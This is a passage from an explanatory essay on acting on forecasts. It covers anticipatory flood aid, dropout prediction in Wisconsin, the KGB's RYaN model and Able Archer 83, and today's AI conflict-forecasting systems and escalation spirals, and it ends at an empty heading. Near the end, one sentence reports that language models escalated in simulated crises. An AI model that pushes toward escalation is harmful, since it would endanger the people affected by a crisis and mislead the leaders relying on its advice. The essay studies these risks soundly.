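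Before the later groups received aid, the share of households with an acceptable diet was about 8 percentage points higher in the early group in Nepal. In Bangladesh it was about 2 points higher, which could be due to chance. Across both countries, households that received aid early also reported less anxiety and depression and more satisfaction with life.

Christian and colleagues found that these differences had almost disappeared by the end of the study, after the second group had been paid. That was eight months after the flood peak in Nepal and less than three months after it in Bangladesh. They still call early payment a pure gain, because the households paid early fared better during the flood and did not fall behind afterwards. The results from Bangladesh support this, since six weeks after their payment, early households were still eating better than the third group, which had received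 nothing.

However, sending aid early is a clear gain only if the flood arrives. WFP chose the recipients in every group before the flood, so the trials left out the main advantage of waiting, which is finding out who has been flooded. Christian and colleagues acknowledge this. Better timing also does not always help. They cite a study in Malawi that moved a public works programme from the harvest to the lean season and found no improvement in food security.

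Nepal's "anticipatory" cash was late. The trigger was met on 8 October, the river peaked on 9 October, and payments began on 11 October. Better AI forecasts could help by giving more notice, provided the payment system can use it. But neither evaluation tested a machine-learning forecast, and the 2020 payments relied on hydrological modelling. The biggest change between 2019 and 2020 was that the money and the list of recipients were ready.

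### Losing people while the forecast improves

A flood reaches a whole district at about the same time, but eviction, unemployment and dropping out of school happen to people one by one and tend to affect those at highest risk first. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) shows that this pattern can make waiting a mistake even when each individual forecast keeps improving.

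In the model, each person has a fixed probability p of failing in each period, for example by being evicted, and anyone who fails leaves the group. In each period the planner also sees whether each remaining person shows a warning sign, such as a missed rent payment. People with a higher p show the sign more often. The planner ranks people by how many times they have shown it and helps those at the top. The ranking error is the chance that a random pair will be in the wrong order.

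Suppose that, of 300 tenants, 100 have a 50% risk of eviction each month, 100 have a 10% risk and 100 have a 5% risk. Suppose also that each tenant is as likely to miss a payment as to be evicted. This table uses these invented figures to show the ranking error for pairs of tenants with different risks, with a coin toss to settle ties.

| Months of payments seen | 50% v 10% | 50% v 5% | 10% v 5% | All remaining pairs |
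|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 28% | 48% | 35% |
| 2 | 20% | 16% | 45% | 31% |
| 3 | 14% | 10% | 43% | 32% |
| 5 | 8% | 4% | 40% | 35% |

Every kind of comparison between tenants gets easier with time, but the overall ranking gets worse after the second month. By the fifth month, about 94 of the 100 tenants at highest risk have lost their homes. Most of the remaining pairs consist of one tenant with a 10% risk and one with a 5% risk, who are hard to tell apart. The planner knows more about each remaining tenant but can no longer help most of those who needed it.

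Theorem 3.1 gives the general condition. The ranking can improve in the next period only if

Var(p)/(1 − E(p))² − O(1/√t) < C/t.

Here E(p) and Var(p) are the mean and variance of risk among the people who remain at time t, C is a constant, and O(1/√t) is a correction that shrinks over time. The right-hand side is the gain from another observation, which falls as t grows because a tenth missed payment adds less information than a second one. The left-hand side is the damage from losing high-risk people, which is greater when risks are more unequal. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and the proof uses several approximations.

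Shirali and colleagues then ask when a planner who can help B of N people should spend the money, if help works perfectly and everyone must get it at once. Over a horizon of T periods, waiting beyond t* cannot increase the total benefit, where

t* = T/2 + [G/4 + (γ + 1/γ)/4 + 1] × [(γ + 1) ln(N/B) + 1].

G is smaller when risks are more unequal, and γ, which is greater than 1, reflects how often warning signs appear. More inequality therefore brings the deadline forward. A larger budget does too, because a planner who can help nearly everyone loses little by ranking them badly.

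Shirali and colleagues take this to mean that planners rarely need to wait past the halfway point. That is too strong for short programmes, because the second term is always positive. When the budget covers one person in ten, that term exceeds eight periods even under the greatest inequality, so a programme that makes monthly decisions for a year would end before its deadline. Their simulations are more useful here because they calculate the best spending schedule directly. With dropout risks estimated from a national study of American pupils, larger budgets favoured earlier spending. Greater inequality had the same effect when the researchers varied the spread of risks.

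The model assumes that risks stay constant without help, that one person's failure does not affect another's, that everyone costs the same to help, and that help is never worth more later. It also assumes that nobody can help a person who has already failed, which fits eviction better than flooding, since WFP can still feed a family whose house is under water. Shirali and colleagues say their results alone are not enough to recommend early or late action in any particular case. But the results show that the value of waiting, which was positive in the earlier example of a loss of 100, can turn negative when the people who would benefit most from help fail in the meantime.

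### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Waiting for better individual data also makes little sense if the data would hardly change who gets help. From 2012, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a yearly forecast of whether each pupil in grades 5 to 8 would finish high school on time. The model used more than 40 facts about each pupil to sort pupils into low, moderate and high risk.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluates the state's forecasts of on-time graduation for about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with under 70% of the high-risk group. The AUC, which measures how well the forecasts ranked pupils by risk, was 0.80. The predicted probabilities were too pessimistic, but schools mainly needed the ranking.

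If a dropout warning works as intended, the school steps in and the pupil graduates, so the prediction turns out wrong. To test whether this happened, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off for the high-risk label and who were otherwise almost identical. Being labelled high-risk instead of moderate-risk raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 12, so the label may have helped or may have had no effect.

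One possible reason is that a teacher can't tell from a score what to do. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no set instructions for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what the schools did.

Perdomo and colleagues then tested whether individual scores were necessary. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about the pupil's school and district, such as school size and local incomes. Of the pupils the full model ranked in the 11% most at risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% for the school and district model. If extra help raises every pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, it does as much good in either group.

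That conclusion depends on help having the same effect on everyone. Among pupils chosen by individual score, 39 in every 100 would not graduate on time without help, compared with 32 in every 100 chosen by school. If help instead got a fixed share of those pupils to graduate on time, choosing by individual score would benefit about a fifth more of them. Ranking by school also overlooks struggling pupils in good schools. But school-level forecasts need no records of a child's absences or test scores, so the state could make them when the child first enrols. They also suit remedies such as smaller classes, which schools can't give to one pupil at a time.

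Perdomo and colleagues conclude that identifying which Wisconsin students need help is fairly easy, and that the main difficulty is finding help that works. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of all dropouts. They warn that the result depends on how segregated Wisconsin's districts are and may not hold in a city like New York.

### A mistaken gift and a mistaken punishment

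The action threshold depends on what a false alarm does to the person it picks out. Suppose that $100 does three units of good if it arrives before a flood and two if it arrives afterwards. An agency that waits can keep the money until a flood comes, so each $100 does two units of good. Whether acting on a forecast beats this depends on what the early action does when no flood follows:

| Effect of acting early if no flood comes | Probability above which acting early is better |
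|---|---|
| One unit of good | 50% |
| Nothing | 67% |
| Three units of harm | 83% |

Cash for a poor family belongs in the first row, and prison or a police search belongs in the last, where the threshold approaches 100% as the harm grows. Even then, the presumption of innocence can rule out such an action, but it doesn't rule out giving someone money. Recipients also have a choice that prisoners don't, since they can turn down the money or spend it on something else.

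Unlike a police force, an aid agency also pays for most of its own false alarms, which gives it a reason to avoid them. But if the aid budget is fixed, sending money to the wrong place leaves less for people who need it. The most serious errors in aid are therefore often failures to identify people who need help, and those people may never learn that a forecast missed them. In Wisconsin, white pupils received worse scores than non-white pupils with the same real chance of graduating, so a school that started with the worst scores would have helped the white pupils first.

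Some help can also harm the people it is meant for. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), Kennise Perry, a former Milwaukee pupil, objected to the high-risk label: "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them". Pople and colleagues think the 2020 cash payments may have worked partly as a flood warning, since the households that received them were more likely to evacuate. After a false alarm, such a family would still have the money, but might have left home and moved its animals for nothing, and might take the next payment less seriously as a warning.

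## The Soviet computer model of a surprise nuclear attack

A false alarm about a nuclear attack is more dangerous than one about a flood, because the other side may mistake the resulting precautions for preparations to attack. From the late 1970s, the Soviet intelligence service, the KGB, tried to forecast a surprise nuclear attack by the United States, partly with a computer. It called the effort RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack".

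Most public information about the computer model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret American review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, partly declassified in 2015. The board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials, but it never saw the model's data. The public version of the review also hides many of its sources.

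### A score for Soviet strength

The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. It had told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that it could no longer assess the balance between the superpowers without a computer model. The database held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves.

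The model set the combined military, economic and political strength of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it.

| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable safety margin |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| Below 40 | Dangerously inferior |

The Politburo reportedly received the results once a month. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The advisory board also repeats a claim, whose source is redacted, that the Soviet Union would then have attacked first within a few weeks. But the board found no sign that the model was tied to any military plan, and could not tell how much the scores influenced the Politburo.

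The score measured relative strength, not the probability of an attack. KGB analysts inferred the risk of an attack from the score by assuming that the United States might strike if it gained decisive superiority. Nobody could calibrate that assumption, because no nuclear power had ever launched a surprise attack on another. The available history counted against it, since the United States had a far larger nuclear arsenal than the Soviet Union throughout the 1950s and did not attack.

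Because the American score was fixed at 100, the Soviet score could also fall without any military change. If Soviet strength had stayed the same, a 12.5% rise in American strength would have lowered the Soviet score from 45 to 40. Some of that rise could have come from ordinary economic growth.

The advisory board suspects that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. They also had reason to feel vulnerable. American simulations suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war aims required. But the simulations were not evidence that anyone in Washington was planning such an attack.

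Other evidence about the computer is patchy. *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study by Fischer, says the KGB used a computer program in early 1981 to estimate that the Soviet Union was, in effect, losing the Cold War. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, also described a large model that assigned weights to military and economic factors, but he said it was in the defence ministry. East German files, published and analysed in *Forecasting Nuclear War* by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, refer to software problems that apparently were never solved. A model of some kind very probably existed, but the thresholds of 40, 60 and 70 rest on the board's hidden sources.

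### What officers abroad had to look for

The KGB also ran a collection programme that relied on people. In May 1981 its chairman, Yuri Andropov, told senior officers that their main objective was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy", in a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), an American research group. This objective made missing those preparations the worst failure and set no limit on false alarms. Andropov wanted the first instructions ready by November, and some field officers thought the instructions were poor because they had been rushed.

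In February 1983, Moscow sent a list of 20 tasks to its London station and others in NATO countries. Officers were to find out where leaders would shelter in a war, check how much blood was in blood banks, and watch military bases, senior officials, and the heads of churches and banks. They had to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. Moscow believed that NATO would need seven to ten days between deciding on a surprise attack and launching it, so spotting these signs might give it days of warning instead of minutes.

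A KGB catalogue from November 1984 lists 292 indicators, including activity in the White House car park. Officers in the United States also had to watch for movements of gold, jewellery and rare paintings. Some indicators were sensible, such as the readiness of the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war. Others reflected how the Soviet bloc would prepare, for example by slaughtering cattle and stockpiling oil. In his commentary on the files, Fischer explains that the KGB and its East German partner relied on visible signs because they had no agents close enough to American leaders to learn of a decision to attack. Yet a third of American strategic nuclear forces were always on alert, so a surprise attack might have needed little visible preparation.

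A sign is useful only if it is more common before an attack than at other times. The catalogue apparently gave the indicators no weights or ranking, and the files do not show how many would have amounted to a warning. If each of the 292 indicators had a 5% chance of appearing in any fortnight for reasons unrelated to an attack, about 15 would appear per fortnight on average. An officer who had to report to Moscow would therefore nearly always have signs to report.

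According to the advisory board, officers in London sent in a story about a local campaign for blood donors because Moscow had asked about blood drives. In March 1984 headquarters praised the report as especially interesting. That month the station also took an item about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". Reports usually gave no specific source, so readers in Moscow could not easily tell that this one came from a newspaper.

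None of the London officers who worked on these reports believed that an attack was imminent. But their reports seemed to confirm Moscow's fears, and Moscow asked for more. In the policing models, reports from crime victims could limit a similar feedback loop. The Soviet loop had no such check, because a fortnight without an attack did not prove that the next fortnight would be safe. The best evidence for the loop comes from Gordievsky and concerns one station, so the loop may have been weaker elsewhere.

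### How an exercise could resemble an attack

Every autumn NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In 1983 it ran from 7 to 11 November, at the end of Autumn Forge, a much larger series of field exercises. Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 less frightening than many have claimed* (2017) warns that writers often confuse the two. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) recounts the exercise's scenario, in which fighting began in Yemen and drew in the superpowers, and Soviet forces then took Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway.

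The 1983 exercise differed from earlier ones. Staff tested a new procedure for releasing nuclear weapons and simulated moving their forces from normal readiness to a general alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. According to the Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?*, the US Air Force admitted in a report that staff had several times mistakenly used the word "strike" for the role of B-52 bombers, which might have misled anyone listening in.

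Soviet officials knew that this was an annual exercise, but that could not fully reassure them, because a real attack might be disguised as one. The February 1983 instructions had warned that NATO would probably attack under cover of manoeuvres or training, and Warsaw Pact exercises were based on the same assumption.

In his commentary on the East German files, Jones matches several indicators in the KGB catalogue to the events of that autumn. American aircraft flew at least 16,000 troops to Europe under radio silence, staff put on protective suits, and NATO changed the format of its nuclear orders. But the catalogue is dated a year after Able Archer. The matches show why the exercise could have alarmed Soviet officers, but they don't show that anyone was checking for those indicators at the time.

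### An alert, and advice to do nothing

The advisory board concluded that the Soviet military response was unparalleled in scale. Helicopters took nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and some units went to 30 minutes' readiness around the clock. From 4 to 10 November air units stopped all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. On 8 or 9 November Moscow asked its KGB stations in Western Europe to report on an alert at American bases, but according to Gordievsky there was no such alert. American intelligence saw no sign of the large-scale mobilisation it expected before a Soviet attack.

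Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then in charge of intelligence for the US Air Forces in Europe, knew that some Soviet air units had raised their alert. When his commander, General Billy Minter, asked whether American forces should react, Perroots said there was "insufficient evidence to justify increasing our real alert posture", according to the National Security Archive. A real NATO alert would have given Soviet commanders better evidence of an attack than anything in the exercise.

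In a 1989 letter, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume IV*, Perroots wrote that Soviet air units had grounded their aircraft without the Americans detecting it, and that the official warning system had never registered the alert. Signals intelligence showed that one Soviet air army in Poland had made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised had he known all this at the time.

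More information might therefore have made the situation worse. Perroots would have learned that the Soviet alert was serious, but not whether Soviet commanders were planning an attack or expecting one. The advisory board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

After a court in 2024 upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original letter, the State Department reissued the volume without its Able Archer documents, including the letter, according to the National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83*. The Archive has republished the documents.

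### Was the fear real?

In May and August 1984 American intelligence agencies told the president that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict and that their talk of war was propaganda. Six years later the advisory board rejected this, arguing that key Soviet leaders really did fear an attack and that the United States may have unintentionally put relations on a "hair trigger". Many of the Soviet measures were secret, which would make little sense if they were meant to frighten the Western public. They were also burdensome. The navy cut the time that submarines on duty needed to launch their missiles from four hours to 20 minutes, and in 1984 the army kept its trucks and troops back from the harvest for the first time since 1968.

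The board's main complaint was that analysts should have estimated both how likely each explanation was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Washington might cancel a few exercises if it wrongly believed that Soviet leaders were afraid, but it might provoke a war if it wrongly believed that they were bluffing. Even a small chance that the fear was real therefore justified some care.

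In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles takes the opposite view. He argues that RYaN was "nowhere near operational" during Able Archer and that the Warsaw Pact watched the exercise calmly. He also says the Soviet alert came before the exercise began on 7 November.

The East German files largely support Miles's first point. According to a report dated 7 November 1983, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, said that Moscow had not yet taken any central decisions on RYaN. The KGB did not set up a special division to assess the indicators until July 1984, and it initially filled 50 of the division's 300 posts. East Germany did not start collecting systematically until 1985. But the KGB's London station had been under orders to report since February 1983, so Miles's description fits the central warning system better than the reporting from abroad.

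The dates are harder to settle. Perroots wrote that the alert began on a Wednesday evening. This was probably 2 November, the date Unredacted gives for an alert ordered by the Soviet General Staff. That date supports Miles's account of when the alert began, but the advisory board reported that aircraft were grounded until 10 November, most of the way through the exercise. An early start also suggests that the alert was a planned precaution rather than panic at what NATO did on the day.

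Soviet officers gave mixed accounts after the Cold War, several of which the National Security Archive has collected. Viktor Yesin, who served in the missile forces, remembered a combat alert. He said they knew NATO was holding an exercise but could not completely rule out a strike. Andrian Danilevich, a military planner, said the General Staff never felt an immediate threat and that the KGB tended to exaggerate what it did not understand. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev did not remember Able Archer at all, though he considered Autumn Forge one of NATO's most dangerous exercises. Eight days after Able Archer ended, Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov wrote in the newspaper *Pravda* that NATO exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from real preparations, a claim he may have believed but that was also useful propaganda.

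The evidence suggests that some Soviet leaders seriously feared an attack in those years and that the forces took precautions in November 1983. It does not show that a Soviet launch was imminent, and the National Security Archive, which takes the war scare seriously, agrees. There is also no evidence that the computer model caused the alert. The only score that has become public, 45, dates from 1984 and was still above the danger line.

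### Comparing the model with modern AI

The decisions people made around the KGB's model are more relevant to modern AI forecasting than the model itself. KGB analysts assumed that American superiority would lead to an attack, Moscow told its officers what to find, and apparently nobody kept track of false alarms. A modern AI warning system would have the same problems if it relied on reports collected this way, and it would still have no past attacks of this kind to learn from. The KGB's model can't show how accurately a modern system would forecast an attack, because it combined factors that experts had chosen, whereas modern systems usually learn patterns from data and can process far more of it.

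### Waiting when there are only minutes

Perroots had no fixed deadline, but a missile warning leaves very little time. The advisory board estimated that Soviet leaders would usually have had no more than ten minutes to choose a response once they had confirmed an attack. It gives these figures for the early 1980s:

| Source of the warning | Approximate time before impact |
|---|---|
| Satellites that detect launches of American land-based missiles | 30 minutes |
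| Older ground radars that detect the same missiles | 13 minutes |
| Improved warning of submarine missiles aimed at Moscow | 15 minutes |
| Warning of Pershing II missiles from West Germany, by Soviet calculations | 8 minutes |

On 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, the satellite system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to judge within minutes whether this was true. He said in later interviews that the system had shown only five missiles, while he expected a real first strike to involve many more. He also distrusted the new system, and the ground radars showed nothing. He correctly decided that it was a false alarm. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from clouds had registered as missile launches.

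The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* says Petrov did not inform his superiors and so averted a panicked retaliation. But Petrov said he phoned them and reported a malfunction. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have waited too, so nobody knows whether a different report would have led to war.

Petrov's superiors could have waited about 17 minutes for the radars and still been able to retaliate. If the missiles had been real, radar would have detected them about 13 minutes before impact, leaving just enough time for a ten-minute decision. Most Soviet missiles in silos could launch within several minutes of an order.

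The second false alarm came after the Cold War. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. To Russian radar crews, it looked like a missile fired from an American submarine. Norway had notified Moscow weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the crews. Their warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who activated the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike and consulted his commanders. They had perhaps ten minutes to decide. They could see that it was a single rocket, and there was no crisis with the United States. Within a few minutes, they could tell from its path that it was not heading for Russia. Accounts differ on how seriously they took the threat.

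In both cases, a few more minutes brought evidence that could settle whether an attack was under way. In the first, radars could check for the missiles, and in the second, the rocket's course would show whether it was heading for Russia. Neither case shows that waiting would have been safe if the attack had been real. Officers who reported a blood drive to Moscow had no comparable way to check whether it meant an attack was coming.

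The Pershing II missiles, which began to arrive in West Germany at the end of 1983, threatened to remove those extra minutes. The United States gave their range as 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow, but Soviet specialists put it at 2,500. If the specialists were right, Soviet leaders would have had about eight minutes in all, less than the ten they needed to decide. This was one reason Moscow wanted signs of an attack days in advance, even though those signs were much weaker evidence than a radar track.

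## AI forecasts of war and the decision to strike first

Unlike the KGB's model, today's conflict-forecasting systems learn from detailed records of recent violence. Foreign ministries and UN agencies use them mostly to plan aid and diplomacy. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, expect AI to influence decisions to go to war more directly, which they call "imminent and inevitable". Whether this is dangerous depends partly on how good the forecasts are and partly on what the other side does when it notices that someone has acted on one.

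### Three systems in use

The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict* describes three of the best-known systems. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO, 2025) gives more detail on VIEWS, which it runs with Uppsala University.

| System | What goes in | What comes out | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIEWS (PRIO and Uppsala) | Past violence, social and economic data, climate, geography, political institutions | Expected deaths each month in conflicts that involve a government, up to three years ahead | UN agencies, the EU's diplomatic service, the British, German and Canadian governments |
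| CAST (ACLED, an American non-profit) | Reports of violence and unrest from some 150 researchers, plus indicators such as infant mortality and peace talks | Numbers of battles, bombings and attacks on civilians, up to six months ahead | UN agencies, the Dutch foreign ministry |
| Integrated Strategic Forecasting, or ISF (RAND) | For a forecast about Iran, data that included no classified intelligence | The probability of a particular political event | Policymakers |

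RAND finished the AI system in February 2026. It shares its name with a method for combining scenarios with forecasts, which Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman describe in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. Experts describe several possible futures and identify the signs that would point to each. They turn those signs into precise questions, and a crowd of forecasters gives each question a probability. These probabilities show which future is becoming more likely. It is unclear how much of this method the AI system uses.

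Even the people who build these systems often don't know what governments do with the forecasts. In PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a progress report to a funder, the VIEWS team writes that it rarely finds out because of political sensitivities. One exception is a project with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization to build the forecasts into the rules for releasing money before a food crisis.

### Good at old wars, poor at new ones

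VIEWS correctly named seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. Wars tend to continue, which makes this record less impressive. ACLED's chief data scientist told The Economist that the best predictor of conflict is past conflict, so repeating the previous year's list would probably get several countries right too.

Comparing a model with a simple rule is a fairer test. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that most models in an earlier contest did worse than a forecast that the number of deaths would not change. In the next contest, 13 teams forecast deaths from July 2024 to June 2025. According to PRIO, a simple benchmark called Conflictology was leading by February 2025.

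The scoring partly explains this. About 87% of the monthly death counts for countries are zero, as are 99% of those for map squares roughly 55 kilometres wide. The benchmarks generally forecast zero deaths wherever there has been no recent violence, and they are nearly always right. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), which presents one of the competing models, points out that in a country that stays peaceful, its model ranks sixth, behind benchmarks that tie for first. It ranks lower because it allows for some chance of violence. A government that wants warning of a new war might still prefer it, since a benchmark that always forecasts peace will miss every outbreak.

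An expected number of deaths can also hide a small risk of many deaths. An average of 1.2 deaths could mean that one or two people will almost certainly die, or that there is a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 99% chance of none. Hegre and colleagues therefore asked the teams to give probabilities for a range of outcomes.

The opposite error, too many warnings, appears close to existing wars. *The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) compares forecasts for the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023. VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 map squares, but only seven squares reached that level. Schincariol's own model forecast eight such squares. This is one example, chosen by the developer of a rival system, but it illustrates a common fault, in which a model predicts violence across the whole area around last year's fighting.

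The Economist cites one success for CAST, a model that correctly forecast two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in the Brazilian state of Ceará in July 2023. One correct forecast is not enough to establish an accuracy rate. The same is true of the company Rhombus Power, which reportedly used AI to predict Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Judging that success would require knowing how many invasions the company had predicted that did not happen.

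*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, April 2025) concluded that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. It gave two main reasons: such events are rare and the records of them patchy, and many depend on one person's decision, which may be impulsive or deliberately concealed. The technology has since advanced, but Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UN Development Programme, told The Economist a year later that all the models still seemed unreliable about new conflicts. His team considers only three public models useful, and only once fighting has begun.

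The VIEWS forecast for 2026 fits that view. Its list of the ten countries with the most expected battle deaths did not include Iran, where American and Israeli strikes started a war on 28 February. Someone using the list to decide which countries to watch would not have chosen Iran. However, the list did not forecast peace there, and Iran may not end the year among the ten deadliest countries.

### A 20% chance that Iran's regime would fall

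In spring 2026, during a truce in that war, The Economist asked RAND whether its new system predicted a popular uprising in Iran. ISF estimated a 20% chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of the year, which was higher than many experts would have estimated. Nobody had vetted the inputs or the result, although people normally vet both when a government agency commissions a forecast.

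As of early December, the Islamic Republic is still in place. According to ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?*, the strikes of 28 February killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and on 8 March clerics chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him. The Economist reported the forecast after that, so the succession presumably doesn't count as replacing the regime.

Power has shifted since then. Mojtaba Khamenei has not appeared in public as leader, and Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader* describes a group of six men, mostly with military backgrounds, who make the main decisions together. In Gulf News' *‘They are calling the shots’*, the director of the CIA says that the Revolutionary Guards effectively run the country and could remove Khamenei. If they removed him before the new year but kept the rest of the system, it would not be a popular uprising, and whether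 the forecast came true might depend on how RAND defined "replacement".

If nothing more happens by 31 December, that alone will not show that the forecast was wrong. A common score for forecasts is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 0 for an event that didn't happen and 1 for one that did. Lower scores are better. ISF's 20% would score 0.04, and an expert's 5% would score 0.0025. If the regime fell instead, ISF would score 0.64 and the expert about 0.90. It would take dozens of forecasts to tell which of them judges risk better and to check whether ISF is calibrated.

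Publishing such a number can also affect the outcome. Scognamillo warns that a forecast of unrest may tempt a regime to crack down before any begins. The crackdown might prevent an uprising or provoke one. The UN's migration agency published a forecast of displacement in Somalia with less geographical detail than it had, apparently because of a similar worry about drawing attention to vulnerable people.

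### How a precaution becomes evidence of an attack

Acting on a forecast about another state's intentions is riskier still, because that state is also watching for signs of an attack. Suppose countries A and B both have nuclear weapons and neither wants a war, but each thinks there is a 5% chance that the other is preparing to attack. In a war, each would suffer 60 units of damage if it struck first and 100 if the other side did. By the threshold rule, a country can expect less damage from striking first only when the probability of an attack is above 60/100, or 60%. At 5%, both countries are far below that threshold.

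Then A's warning system raises a false alarm, and A takes a precaution. B can see the precaution but not the reason for it. Suppose a country preparing an attack is three times as likely to make this kind of military move as one that isn't. Each time one side sees the other make such a move, it triples its estimate of the odds of an attack.

| Step | Whose estimate changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
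| A's system raises a false alarm | A's | 5% | 15% |
| A disperses its bombers | B's | 5% | 14% |
| B puts its missile crews on alert | A's | 15% | 35% |
| A moves troops to the border | B's | 14% | 32% |
| B drives its missiles out of their bases | A's | 35% | 61% |

A has now crossed its threshold and attacks B, which never intended to attack it. Each side drew a reasonable conclusion from what it saw, and the false alarm now seems correct because B did prepare its missiles.

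A could have avoided this by allowing for the effect of its own bombers. A frightened but peaceful B would very likely go on alert after seeing them disperse. If the chance of that was 80%, and the chance that a B planning an attack would go on alert was 90%, the alert is very weak evidence of a planned attack, and A should raise its estimate only from 15% to about 17%. To make this correction, A needs to know that B noticed the bombers and that its alert was a response to them, which A may not know, especially if it tried to move them secretly. Software that tracks an opponent's forces without recording its own side's moves would make the error every time. The crime model in Los Angeles had a similar flaw, because it had no term for where officers had been.

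Better reasoning does not remove the danger entirely. A may realise that B is only frightened and still worry that B will strike first to avoid being struck. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. This fear becomes more serious as the advantage of striking first grows. If A's loss from a war it starts were 20 instead of 60, its threshold would fall to 20%, and A would attack as soon as B's missile crews went on alert.

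The numbers are invented, and real governments can break the chain, for example by telephoning each other. NATO may have broken such a chain at the second step in 1983, when it decided not to raise its real alert level.

### When invented scenarios look like predictions

Besides estimating the probability of a crisis, generative AI can describe how it might unfold, including the opponent's supposed intentions and each side's next moves, and illustrate it with maps and missile paths. Military planners have long written scenarios like this to prepare people for events they might not otherwise have considered. They have treated these scenarios differently from forecasts, which estimate how likely an event is, and have usually not attached probabilities to them.

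"Synthetic foresight" is a term for AI output that mixes imagined futures with likely ones, so that leaders mistake the first for the second. The theory behind the term describes three ways this mistake could worsen a nuclear crisis.

AI forecasts may make extreme scenarios seem normal. Intelligence analysts have usually been reluctant to predict unlikely disasters, because such predictions nearly always turn out wrong and damage the analyst's reputation. A language model has no reputation to protect and can produce hundreds of such predictions. If it repeatedly describes a Chinese nuclear response to American ships in the Taiwan Strait, planners may start to prepare for one, and the preparations may continue after everyone has forgotten where the idea came from. The models' training data could make this worse, because scholars have written far more about crises that escalated than about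 those that leaders quietly settled, which leave less to study.

AI may also infer hostility where there is none. After American strikes on Iran in 2025, Iran fired at an American base in Qatar in a way designed to avoid casualties. Human analysts understood this as restraint. A system that sorts events into categories might have recorded only an attack on an American base. Agreement between several AI systems would not be very reassuring, because they may have been trained on the same material and share the same mistake.

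Finally, the scenarios may change what both sides do, leading to the spiral described above with an AI system on each side. In a fictional example set in 2028, an American system puts the probability of Chinese missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa within 96 hours at 82%. American forces disperse their aircraft. A Chinese system classifies this as preparation for an attack and puts the probability of an American strike at 91%, so China mobilises its missile brigades. The American system then raises its own figure to 95%. Officers who suggest that China may be holding an exercise are less persuasive than the forecast.

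The evidence for all this is theory, historical analogy and fiction. The 82% figure and the officers who ignore their colleagues come from a story. Language models have also escalated in simulated crises, but those experiments have problems too. In a 2024 exercise hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, AI advice slowed the decisions of human players acting as leaders in a simulated Taiwan crisis, because they stopped to examine the reasoning behind the recommendations instead of deferring to them blindly. The extra time could be useful caution, or a dangerous delay if an attack is real.

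The theory is most convincing about the percentages in AI forecasts. There are no comparable attacks to count, so nobody can check whether a figure such as 82% is calibrated. A leader who would question a colonel's hunch may not realise that the AI's figure is no better supported.

### How AI could help to prevent a war

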